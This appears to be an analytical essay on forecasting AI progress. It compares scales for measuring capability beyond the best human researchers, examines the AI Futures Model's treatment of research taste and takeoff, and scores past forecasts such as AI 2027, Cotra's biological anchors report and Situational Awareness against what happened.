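The table sorts the kinds of statements that forecasters make by the scale they need. The dates and levels are invented.

| Statement | Scale needed |
|---|---|
| Model B is more capable than model A | Ordinal |
| AI passed the median researcher in January 2027 and the best in January 2029 | Ordinal |
| The crossing took two years | Ordinal, plus a calendar |
| AI gained as much after 2029 as during the crossing | Interval |
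| Progress is accelerating | Interval |
| AI will end up 2.5 gaps above the best researcher | Interval |
| AI is now twice as capable | Ratio |

If a change of scale keeps models in the same order, their rankings stay the same, and so do the dates at which AI passes a given level, because a model above that level on one scale is above it on the other. In *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, Larsen would rather discuss such dates, including when AI will automate coding, all of AI research and roughly the whole economy, and how much time will separate these milestones, than argue over whether progress counts as fast or slow.

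Changing the scale also leaves the median forecast unchanged, but it can change the average. If three forecasters predict horizons of 1, 4 and 100 hours, the median is 4 hours on any scale. The average is 35 hours if one averages the hours, but about 7 hours if one averages their logarithms and converts the result back to hours.

The sizes of future gains depend on the scale of measurement, and so does whether progress is accelerating. A trend that is linear in ECI points is exponential in hours, and a linear trend in hours slows down when plotted on a logarithmic scale. So "the pace has doubled" is a claim about one particular scale, unless it comes from comparing the times taken to get between the same levels. If one company took twelve months to get from one level to another, and a second company took four months to get between the same two levels with AI's help, the second was three times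 as fast on every scale.

Measuring progress in years partly avoids dependence on the scale, for the same reason. Suppose an automated company reaches in one year the level that ordinary progress would have reached in five. It has made five years of progress on any scale that preserves the order of capability levels, because the two levels are equal on all such scales. But once AI is doing the research, nobody will see where ordinary progress would have led. The forecaster has to estimate that by extending the old trend, which requires choosing a scale.

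## Extending the trend beyond the best humans

Most forecasters who extend the old trend past human level base their scale on the differences between people. Readers have some idea of how a very good researcher differs from an ordinary one, and a company can sometimes observe the effect of that difference, for example by comparing how much two researchers learn from the same amount of computing time. These comparisons end at the best researcher, so someone who forecasts an AI system "two gaps above the best" has to decide how to extend the scale beyond that point.

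### Ranks and standard deviations

In his essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt extends the scale beyond the best humans by imagining many Earths. Someone 5 SD above the median is about as good as the best person in a field of 2 million. Finding someone at 6 SD would mean searching about 500 Earths, each with a field of that size.

| SD above the median | Position in a field of 2 million |
|---|---|
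| 0 | 1,000,000th |
| 1 | about 317,000th |
| 2 | about 45,500th |
| 3 | about 2,700th |
| 4 | 63rd |
| 5 | best of about 2 Earths |
| 6 | best of about 500 Earths |
| 7 | best of about 400,000 Earths |
| 9 | best of about 4 trillion Earths |
| 11 | best of about 3 × 10²¹ Earths |

Greenblatt's median forecast ends at the bottom of this table. The automated company's AI starts slightly below the best human researchers, gains 7.2 SD over the year and finishes about 11 SD above the field's median. He guesses that human variation runs out at around 7 to 9 SD, at least without aggressive genetic engineering, in which case no number of Earths would produce a person at 11 SD. He treats the normal curve as describing an underlying quality that differs between people, and he assumes that effective compute can keep increasing this quality after biology has reached its limit, which human data can't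 test.

He considers two ways in which AI might move along this scale. In the rank model, each OOM of effective compute divides the number of people who are better than the AI by 20. In the SD model, each OOM adds 1.2 SD. After a gain of x OOMs:

rank model: share of people who are better = s₀ × 20^(−x)

SD model: share of people who are better = 1 − Φ(z₀ + 1.2x)

Here s₀ is the share at the start, z₀ is the same starting point in SD, and Φ gives the share of a normal population below a given point. Far above the median, the normal curve's tail shrinks roughly as e^(−z²/2). The logarithm of the share therefore falls with the square of z in the SD model, but in a straight line in the rank model. The two models' predictions diverge very quickly beyond the upper middle of the human range. The next table starts from an AI system as good as the tenth-best person, which is Greenblatt's guess for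 AI research at the point of full automation.

| OOMs gained | Rank model | SD model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10th best | 10th best |
| 1 | best of 2 Earths | best of about 50 Earths |
| 2 | best of 40 Earths | best of about 110,000 Earths |
| 3 | best of 800 Earths | best of about 900 million Earths |
| 6 | best of 6.4 million Earths | best of about 3 × 10²⁴ Earths |

Greenblatt points out that these are only two of many possible shapes for the tail.

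### Go and the top of the human range

Greenblatt thinks the rank model predicts progress that is too slow beyond the best humans, and he uses Go as an example. He estimates that the strongest Go program developers could make today with 10²⁵ operations would be 3 to 8 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute beyond the point where programs first beat the best human. He expects it would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths, and thinks perhaps no number of Earths would produce a serious opponent. Under the rank model, a program 3 OOMs past the best human would only match the best player from 8,000 Earths, and one 5 OOMs past would match the best from 3.2 million. Under the SD model, a program would surpass the best player from a billion Earths after about 3 OOMs.

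The example is weaker at the top of his range, because 8 OOMs correspond to about 26 billion Earths even in the rank model. It is also a thought experiment, and the figure of a billion Earths is Greenblatt's own judgement.

Near the top of the human range, he has the opposite worry, that the SD model predicts overly fast progress. Actual progress in Go around that range was slower than AlphaGo Zero's training run suggests, and he guesses that the original AlphaGo, which began by imitating human play, was substantially slower.

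For AI research, the expected crossing time depends on whether the rank model or the SD model is used. Going from 1,000th best to best in a field of 2 million takes 2.3 OOMs in the rank model, or about two years at 15-fold growth a year. In the SD model it takes 1.3 OOMs, or just over one year. Going from the median to the best, from 1.5 to 4.5 SD, takes 2.8 years in the rank model and 2.1 in the SD model.

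If Greenblatt is right about both parts of the scale, counting gaps will underestimate progress after automation. A forecaster who had seen AI cross one gap in 2.8 years would expect five more years of progress to add 1.8 gaps, or 5.3 SD. But if AI gains 1.2 SD per OOM once it is past the best humans, those five years would add roughly 7 SD.

### The AI Futures Model

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* makes the fullest use of crossing times. In the model it describes, which the AI Futures Project released in December 2025, research taste drives most of the progress once AI does all the coding. An automated company soon has more coding labour than it has the computing power to use, so it then gains most by choosing better experiments. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, an early attempt to measure taste, similarly calls it a multiplier on compute, because a model that picks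 the right experiment learns more from the same hardware.

The model handles taste in four steps:

1. An AI system's taste, in human SD, rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute E, so z = s × log E + c.
2. The value of taste rises exponentially with SD. The median researcher counts as 1 and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, 3.1 SD higher, counts as 3.7. The formula is 3.7^(z/3.1), so each SD multiplies the value by about 1.5.
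3. Research effort is the value of taste multiplied by experiment throughput, which depends on coding labour and on compute for experiments.
4. Research effort improves software S according to dS/dt = S^(1−β) × effort, where β is again the rate at which new ideas become harder to find.

The first two steps make the value of taste a power of effective compute, E^m, where m is the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute. If compute and coding stay fixed, only better software raises E, and the growth rate of software is proportional to S^(m−β). If m is greater than β, better taste speeds up research more than growing difficulty slows it down, so progress accelerates without more compute or better coding. The AI Futures Project calls this a taste-only singularity.

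The AI Futures Project estimated the slope s from how quickly AI systems had moved through the human range on a variety of metrics. This is essentially Greenblatt's alternative method, applied to a single skill and measured in effective compute instead of years.

With Eli Lifland's median parameters, m is 0.248 and β is 0.315. Each doubling of the research speed-up then takes 2^(β/m − 1) = 1.2 times as long as the one before, so improvements in taste alone don't produce a singularity. But the parameters are very uncertain, and 38% of the simulations produce a taste-only singularity. In 17%, the acceleration is at least as strong as in the older model behind AI 2027, where each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last. The AI Futures Project attributes most of the difference between the two models to the new estimate of how fast taste improves.

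A simulation without a taste-only singularity can still reach superintelligence fairly soon, because the full model also includes growing compute and further automation of coding. With Lifland's parameters, the median run takes about five years to get from fully automated coding to superintelligence. Davidson and Houlden estimate a higher probability of acceleration, about 60%, but they also count the benefit of running more copies as software becomes more efficient, so the two probabilities aren't directly comparable.

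At Lifland's median value for m, 0.248, a tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies the value of taste by about 1.8, which is 1.35 SD. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, AI would need just under two years to cover 3.1 SD. Greenblatt's hypothetical crossing time was two years, and he estimated that skill in general rises 1.2 SD per tenfold increase. The two estimates aren't fully independent, because Lifland commented on Greenblatt's essay before publication, and comparing them assumes that both count effective compute in the same way.

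### Milestones measured in gaps

The model defines milestones beyond the best researcher as multiples of the gaps between people. The numbers in the table were calculated by assuming that the top researcher is at the 99.9th percentile and ignoring the model's upper limit on taste.

| Milestone | Definition | SD above the median researcher | Value of taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher | Matches the top human researcher's taste | 3.1 | 3.7 |
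| Superintelligent AI researcher | Exceeds the top researcher by twice the median-to-top gap | 9.3 | 51 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Exceeds the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks | varies by task | varies by task |

The gap is measured as a ratio, as it was for Kokotajlo and Lifland, so "twice the gap" means multiplying by 3.7 two more times. If the AI Futures Project had measured the gap by subtraction, the superintelligent researcher's taste would be worth only 9.1 times the median researcher's (3.7 + 2 × 2.7), and AI would pass the milestone far sooner.

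Another problem with the definition of superintelligence is that the gap between the median professional and the best depends on who enters the profession. The gap is wider in a large profession that admits nearly everyone than in a small, selective one. The AI Futures Project therefore uses the median of an imagined group in which everyone who took the SAT, the American college admission test, has trained professionally for the task. This gives every profession the same starting population, but nobody can observe the resulting median.

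### Does more skill keep paying?

A superintelligent AI researcher in this sense is beyond any person who could exist, and the factor of 51 comes entirely from extending a formula. Thomas Kwa, commenting on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, wrote that he had no idea whether someone 9 SD above the human median could find 50 times better research ideas. He also suggested that taste and coding ability may be two ends of one spectrum, from large tasks to small ones, and his own simpler model for METR doesn't separate them. If he is right, a separate crossing time for taste has little meaning.

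One of the model's developers replied that the model limits how good taste can get, so the value of taste grows more slowly than an exponential in practice. The developer considered the exponential a good approximation around the human range and cited a survey of 12 people. The AI Futures Project used their answers to compare the value of one standard deviation of taste between the 90th percentile and the top with its value between the median and the top. The ratio was 1.01 assuming 1,000 researchers and 0.95 assuming 100, so an extra standard deviation seems to be worth about as much near the top as lower down. With 12 respondents this is weak evidence, and it can't show whether the pattern continues above the top.

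Greenblatt suggests checking for diminishing returns by comparing people about 2 SD above the mean with the best people. He thinks a company's best AI research scientists are much better than its median ones at using compute, so he doesn't expect returns to disappear as soon as AI passes the best. However, 6 SD beyond the best is more than the distance from the median to the best, and he finds it plausible that returns drop sharply a little past the human range.

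Jaffe and Sherburn measured one research skill with a known ceiling. They asked AI models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from TasteVal, given a description of each experiment and the results of earlier ones. Guessing that the score would be the same as last time gave an average error of 0.61 on their scale. Even a perfect predictor would have an error of at least 0.21, because the same experiment gives slightly different scores when repeated. The best models have closed about half of the gap between these two numbers. If the current trend continues, future models would close 90% of it by October 2030, leaving little room for improvement on this task however capable AI becomes.

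Research as a whole has a less obvious limit than predicting results does. A company that can predict results almost perfectly can still look for better questions, or move to research where extra skill helps more. It may even find ideas that are still unused because no human could have had them. This would make the returns to extra skill higher just above the human range than within it.

But taste may depend on experience as well as ability. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) tested how well 13 language models predicted the effects of untried changes in AI experiments. The correlation between predicted and actual rankings ranged from −0.36 to 0.62 without additional research knowledge and from 0.64 to 0.90 with it, so the weakest model with the knowledge did better than the strongest without it. If that holds for taste generally, a smarter AI system will also need more experimental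 results to learn from, and an automated company with nearly fixed compute can't quickly increase its supply of them. The first step of the AI Futures Model leaves this out because it derives taste from effective compute alone.

AI's uneven abilities make the crossing time hard to define, and they also affect what comes after the crossing. The next 3 SD of progress might come mostly from the parts of the job where AI was still behind, and in that case it would be very different from the difference between a median researcher and a great one.

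### Experiments on research taste

The AI Futures Project built its model without a direct measurement of how fast AI's research taste was improving. Jaffe and Sherburn have since provided one for part of research taste with TasteVal, a set of eight research tasks such as choosing the training data for a small language model. They recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and gave each person and each AI model up to 40 hours on a single graphics processor. Scores compare each model with the best human attempt at each task. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03, meaning the best human attempt needed only about 3% as much computing time to reach the same result. Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37.

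These results don't necessarily put Opus 5.5 above the best humans. With 24 experts and eight tasks, there were about three experts per task. By the AI Futures Model's formula, the best of three typical researchers has about 1.4 times the median researcher's taste. A score of 2.3 would put Opus 5.5 at about 3.3 times the median, slightly below a top researcher's 3.7. This estimate assumes that the recruited experts resemble researchers at an AI company.

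The speed at which AI crosses the gap between median and top performers is even less certain than its position. The best models' scores doubled every 14 months before December 2025 and now double every 3 months. If the gap is a factor of 3.7, or 1.9 doublings, crossing it would take about 26 months at the older rate and under six months at the newer one. Over five more years of progress, AI would advance by another 2.3 such gaps at the older rate and more than ten at the newer one. These estimates are not corrected for AI's help during 2026.

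The faster rate may not last, because the models haven't needed original ideas to achieve it. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the solutions by novelty. Most either tuned a known method or combined several. None of them contained a structural component that was new to the literature, and neither did about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs. The human experts' solutions didn't either, which suggests that the tasks don't require such inventions, though research that advances the frontier sometimes does.

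The tasks are also tidier than most real research because they come with a quick, reliable measure of success. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld that measure on four tasks, the scores of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, though the drop wasn't statistically significant with so few tasks. The stronger and weaker models lost similar proportions of their scores, which is some reason to think that messier work lowers the level of AI's taste without changing how fast it improves.

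TasteVal gives its participants a problem to work on, so it doesn't test whether they can choose one. Models do worse on tests of choosing and judging ideas:

- *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI research proposals with the work of human research communities. The models reached about 26% of the human level in matching the literature that researchers cited, and 18% in matching their ideas. Experts who reviewed proposals without knowing their source marked AI down most on expected success. They rated proposals with ideas that no human paper shared the lowest, so these were probably weak ideas rather than missed opportunities.
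- On TASTE, a test from Anthropic, models choose which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The best model, Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for experienced researchers and 50% for guessing.

Neither test would work well for AI that is better than any human researcher. An AI with superhuman taste might lose points for disagreeing with human experts when it was right. Scoring against actual results avoids this. In *rTaste* (2026), an AI agent reads a recent paper, proposes five experiments, predicts whether each will succeed and ranks them before any are run. TasteVal also scores against actual results, and human experts score well below the maximum on its tasks.

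Since December 2025, TasteVal scores have doubled with every 4.6-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In his August 2026 parameters for the AI Futures Model, Kokotajlo had assumed a doubling about every 8 points. When Jaffe and Sherburn replaced his rate with theirs, the probability of a taste-only singularity rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation rather than a forecast. It assumes that the rate continues, that it also applies to research at a much larger scale, and that AI gets better at choosing problems as quickly as at designing experiments. The result also depends on the period used, since a doubling took 15.7 points before December 2025, and that rate would have lowered the probability.

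The AI Futures Project responded more cautiously. According to *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), Lifland saw the TasteVal work before publication and raised his estimate of the taste slope from 2.1 to 2.3, and of the value of a top researcher's taste from 3.7 to 4 times the median. If his other inputs had stayed at their December values, each doubling in the median case would take about 7% longer than the last, rather than 20% longer. The same update made very fast takeoffs less likely by including the time it takes to train a model with better algorithms. The December version had let a company benefit from those algorithms immediately.

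## How forecasts of this kind have fared

No company has fully automated its AI research, so nobody can yet check forecasts of the progress that would follow. The closest tests are forecasts of progress over one to six years in which people still did most of the research. These show how well forecasters can extend a trend in capability, but not how well they can estimate how many years' worth of progress automated researchers would make in one year.

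A forecast like this can fail because the trend changes or because the forecaster misjudged one of the inputs, such as growth in compute or how much AI helps researchers. Sometimes AI reaches the predicted level on time, but that level means something different from what the forecaster thought.

### One year ahead

Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, asked its readers to predict where AI would stand at the end of the year. Epoch AI later worked with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project to score the 421 forecasts. The forecasters tended to expect fast progress, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

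The table's starting values for RE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath include OpenAI's o3, which was new at the time. The last column is the actual gain divided by the gain the median forecaster expected.

| Question | Start | Median forecast | End of 2025 | Actual gain ÷ expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software issues) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.6 |
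| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 2.3 |

On average, AI gained about 15% more on the five benchmarks than the median forecaster expected, though the median forecast was too high on some of them. Some people who gave low forecasts for Cybench based them on how hard the tasks looked instead of extending the trend. Others thought developers would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores. On SWE-bench Verified, some forecasters expected a quick climb to around 90% because benchmark scores usually rise fast once they leave the bottom of the range.

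The revenue forecast was the worst, partly because the survey gave forecasters an OpenAI figure from August 2024. The correct starting total was about $6.4 billion. But many forecasters also assumed that revenue would grow two- to threefold a year, when it actually grew 4.8-fold. Even from the correct starting total, their assumption would have given at most $19.2 billion.

This is the closest available test in subject matter, because RE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified and Cybench involve skills needed for AI research. It was also fairly easy, because the forecasts covered one year of progress, whereas Greenblatt's median for the year after full automation covers five years of progress. Also, o3 had just raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24%, so more than half of the eventual rise to 40.7% had already happened.

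### A trend that changed speed

Forecasts for 2026 did worse. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of progress with what several groups had expected. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. What they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

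| Question | Who forecast it | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | Most forecasters | 3 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90bn | $100bn by July 2026 |
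| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 4% | 5.7% |
| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | More than 1,000 AI researchers | about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts were more bullish than most. He expected AI to reach a time horizon of about six hours at 80% success by the end of 2026, and in October it was on course to do so. But he gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem like the one in the last row by the end of 2027. His forecast for AI revenue may turn out too high. He agreed with most forecasters that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment, and so far it hasn't.

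Most of these misses happened because the faster pace that began in 2024 continued, so they are not independent evidence that forecasters are too cautious. In early 2025 nobody knew whether that pace would last, so Todd often put his forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was a reasonable way to handle the uncertainty, and it would have looked good if progress had slowed again.

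Todd's other mistake was not fully appreciating that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is about as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. The two steps are roughly equal on the S-shaped curve behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, where the first doubles the odds of success and the second multiplies them by 2.25. Extending percentages in a straight line therefore greatly underestimates progress while scores are low. Todd says his forecasts improved once he corrected both mistakes, at the end of 2025.

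METR's seven-month trend allows a cleaner test, because METR published it in March 2025 and has kept measuring. The best time horizon was about one hour in February 2025, so three doublings over the next 21 months would have brought it to 8 hours by November 2026. By then, the best models had reached 27 hours on METR's newer tasks, a level the old trend would have reached only in November 2027. Extending the most recent models' faster doubling time of about four months would have given 38 hours, which is closer.

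The size of the error depends on the measure. On FrontierMath, AI made progress in 13 months that Todd had expected to take more than four years. A forecaster who measured 2025 and 2026 in years of expected progress would have found a speed-up of about 1.6 times using METR's old trend, and more than 3 times using Todd's expectations for FrontierMath.

Forecasters can also easily declare a forecast wrong too soon. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast was a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% range of 15 to 40 hours. Extending the long-run trend would have given slightly under 20. In March, after METR had measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, she wrote that her forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative. Eight months later, METR's figure had risen to 27 hours, close to her median. METR's new tasks are harder, so the comparison is rough,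 but the January forecast no longer looks like a clear miss.

### Inputs that grew faster than expected

Cotra's "biological anchors" report of 2020 is a longer test. It is too early to score its median date of 2050, but its inputs can be checked. The report assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed to train a given AI system every two to three years. Later measurements put the halving time for language models at about eight months, or roughly a threefold improvement each year. Over ten years, halving every two and a half years cuts the compute needed by a factor of 16, while a threefold improvement each year cuts it by a factor of about 59,000, a difference of more than three and a half orders of magnitude from a single parameter.

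A later model by Tom Davidson used similar comparisons with the brain and also included AI's help with research. With his original settings, it predicted human-level AI in 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed. Updating the model with the newer data leaves its basic argument unchanged but, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, moves its median about a decade earlier, to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

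Measuring progress in years keeps this kind of error out of the past record, but the error can still affect the estimate of how far an automated company would get with nearly fixed compute.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast of this type in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4 had taken AI from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student. He expected another jump of the same size by 2027, because compute and algorithms were each adding about half an order of magnitude a year and developers were turning chatbots into agents.

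Measured by time horizon, AI has already made another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, as Aschenbrenner forecast, and if anything sooner than he expected. At METR's seven-month pace, the horizon would have doubled about seven times between those two models. It has doubled nearly nine times since, from 3.6 minutes for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 to 27 hours. Aschenbrenner also thought it plausible that models would be able to do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. That remains uncertain, and in November 2026 OpenAI still described humans as central to AI development. School ages are a poor guide here because, unlike any student, models have solved famous open problems in mathematics while failing most complex coding tasks of one particular kind.

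Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario from 2021, made many specific claims about the next five years. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that the technical claims mostly held up. These included claims that chatbots would write notes to themselves, that agents would follow, and that the largest training run in 2024 would use around 5 × 10²⁵ operations. Most of the political and cultural forecasts failed. This record is encouraging for extrapolating technical trends, but people remember the scenario largely because it did well.

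### The dispute over AI 2027's timeline model

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which AI automates its own research during 2027. When they published it, they considered 2027 the most likely year for this, but their median dates were somewhat later. In a supplement, they modelled the arrival date of a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do all of a company's coding far faster than its best engineers.

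The simpler of their two methods extends METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate, starting from 15 minutes with a doubling time of 4.5 months. The forecasters gave about a 40% chance that the doubling time would stay constant apart from AI's help with research. They gave roughly the same chance to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for n doublings on that curve is

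4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

The total never exceeds 45 months, however large n becomes, so the horizon becomes infinite within four years from any starting point. The next table shows the effect on the forecast, leaving out AI's help. The model's two main forecasters each chose one of the two thresholds for a superhuman coder, converted here at 2,000 working hours a year.

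| Starting horizon | Horizon needed | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 1.5 months | 206 months | 45 months |

Starting 60 billion times lower delays the result by more than 13 years if the doubling time is constant, but by only 15 months on the superexponential curve. The data on current models hardly affect the result, which depends almost entirely on the 10% assumption. The original model included no uncertainty in that number.

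An outside critic who went through the code made this and several other objections in 2025. The formula for how much AI speeds up progress implied that progress was already about two thirds faster than in 2022, although one of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools sped up algorithmic progress by only 3–30%. The critic also fitted two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to METR's 11 data points. Both fitted closely, but one gave an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months.

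The model's developers accepted several corrections, paid the critic a $500 bounty and treated the 10% figure as uncertain in a later version. But they still thought a superhuman coder by 2027 was a serious possibility. They argued that an AI system that outperforms people at tasks of every length would in a sense have an infinite horizon, and that going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks is probably easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. They also preferred guessing at an important factor to leaving it out for lack of data.

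These are reasonable arguments for some acceleration at very long horizons, but weak support for a steady 10% acceleration that begins at a 15-minute horizon. The developers agreed that their choice of curve was fairly arbitrary. Leaving the factor out would also be a guess, because it would assume zero acceleration.

The developers had also shared a graph that did not represent the model's typical results. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that METR's 80% horizon had grown 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the original model that matched the scenario's speed, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the mistaken graph. This doesn't settle the dispute about the curve, because after nine months the constant and superexponential versions differ by only about an eighth of a doubling, far too little to see in METR's data.

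### Five years later, then two years earlier

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the model. With median settings, the date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. For the constant version of the old model, the delay was a little over three years. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gives a rough breakdown of the five-year delay.

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
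| New parameter estimates, mostly for the time horizon | about 1 year |
| Less help from AI before it can do all the coding | about 2 years |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | about 1 year |
| Compute for experiments included as an input | about 1 year |

Only about 0.6 years of this came from the 80% horizon growing more slowly than expected. Most of the rest came from revising the model. In the old version, if AI doubled researchers' output, software would improve twice as fast forever, even as good ideas became harder to find. The old version also overestimated how much AI would help before coding was fully automated, partly because of a bug.

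New data then moved the forecasts the other way. The table shows median dates for the Automated Coder, a slightly weaker milestone that replaced the superhuman coder.

| Published | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 2030 | mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) attribute the April change mainly to METR's revised series and to new models that continued the fast trend. They shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5.

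By August they had added two ways of predicting the date that don't use the time horizon. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue, and the other extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers, assuming that the speed-up minus 1 grows exponentially. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, Kokotajlo estimated a current speed-up of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required speed-up of 20. The speed-up minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. In the full model, all three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates. This made him somewhat more confident, though he had chosen the settings for all three himself.

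Another surprise came within three months, when METR reported that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI's help alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in the most aggressive of their August forecasts, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. They now all expect an AI system to match the best human researchers in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. They considered several explanations for the model's failure but reached no firm conclusion.

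These changes suggest that dates from such models can easily be wrong by several years. The pace of progress was much easier to forecast, and AI 2027 did well at this for a scenario that many readers considered extreme. Lifland and Kokotajlo measured how far AI had moved along the path the scenario described, which is also a way of counting in years of progress. In February 2026 their overall figure was 65% of the predicted pace. By August, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* put it at 70–90%.

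Individual measures varied, though. OpenAI's revenue at the end of 2025 was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, up only slightly from 72%, whereas the scenario had predicted 85%.

AI's effect on the speed of research was the hardest part to get right. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that the speed-up at the end of 2025 was only about as large as they had originally assumed for the start of the scenario. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that the speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. AI improved a lot in between, but the two judgements also rest on different evidence, and METR's estimate has a wide range. The speed-up is the least reliable input to the forecast and also one of the most important, because counting in years uses it twice.

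### Reaching a level without the expected effect

RE-Bench shows that a forecast can be right about a test score but misleading about what AI can do. A score of 1 corresponds to a baseline set by human experts. The median forecaster expected AI to pass that score in 2025, and it did. This did not mean that AI could replace those experts. Epoch AI notes that the test's tasks have clear goals and quick feedback, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code and many jobs at once.

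Experts also disagree about which time horizon matters. The two thresholds for a superhuman coder in the original AI 2027 model, 1.5 months and 10 years, differ by a factor of 80. In April 2026 Kokotajlo lowered the horizon he required for the Automated Coder from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a doubling time of four months, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months. The August update expresses doubt that any finite time horizon corresponds to the milestone.

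A forecast's accuracy also depends on the kind of task. Greenblatt had greatly underestimated AI's horizon on software tasks with easily checked results. He also wrote for Redwood Research that the horizon on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies was shorter than on METR's tasks, probably by a factor of two or three. A correct forecast of the horizon on METR's tasks would therefore have been far too low for easily checked software tasks and too high for typical tasks at an AI company.

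*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) raises a similar objection to the AI Futures Project's latest forecast, which gives a 35–65% chance that AI will match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. Tadepalli argues that METR's findings are evidence only about the automation of AI research, since an AI system could be better than every AI researcher and still lack the data it needs to master other fields. This seems right, and it applies to counting gaps too. A gain of two and a half gaps in research skill does not by itself imply an equal gain in medicine or law.

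### Tasks with no trend to extend

The forecasts that did best were about tasks AI could already do to some extent. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) thinks extrapolation is often reliable for such tasks, but not for tasks AI can't yet do at all, because those have no trend to extend. He expects most of AI's future economic value to come from tasks it can't yet do.

His evidence is a series of past failures. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far the field had come towards human-level ability in the previous 20 years, and extrapolated from their answers that getting there would take a century or more. Economists in 2013 thought computers would be best at tasks for which a programmer could write out the rules, but deep learning soon proved them wrong. A 2016 table of important AI abilities by the researcher Andrew Ng omitted programming, mathematics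 and question answering, all of which mattered greatly by 2025. In each case, people imagined future AI as a better version of the AI they knew.

Erdil would instead estimate how hard a task is from what the human brain needs to perform it. He thinks developers already have enough computing power and data to match a brain on most tasks, and lack only a good enough learning algorithm. He assumes that finding one could take as little compute as AI development has used so far, which is at most about 10³⁰ operations, or as much as 10⁴⁵, a limit he derives from evolution. If every order of magnitude in that range is equally likely, a thousandfold increase in compute by 2030 would cover 3 of the 15, giving about a 20% chance of finding the algorithm by then. He halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, but says the true probability should be significantly higher because developers can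 make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

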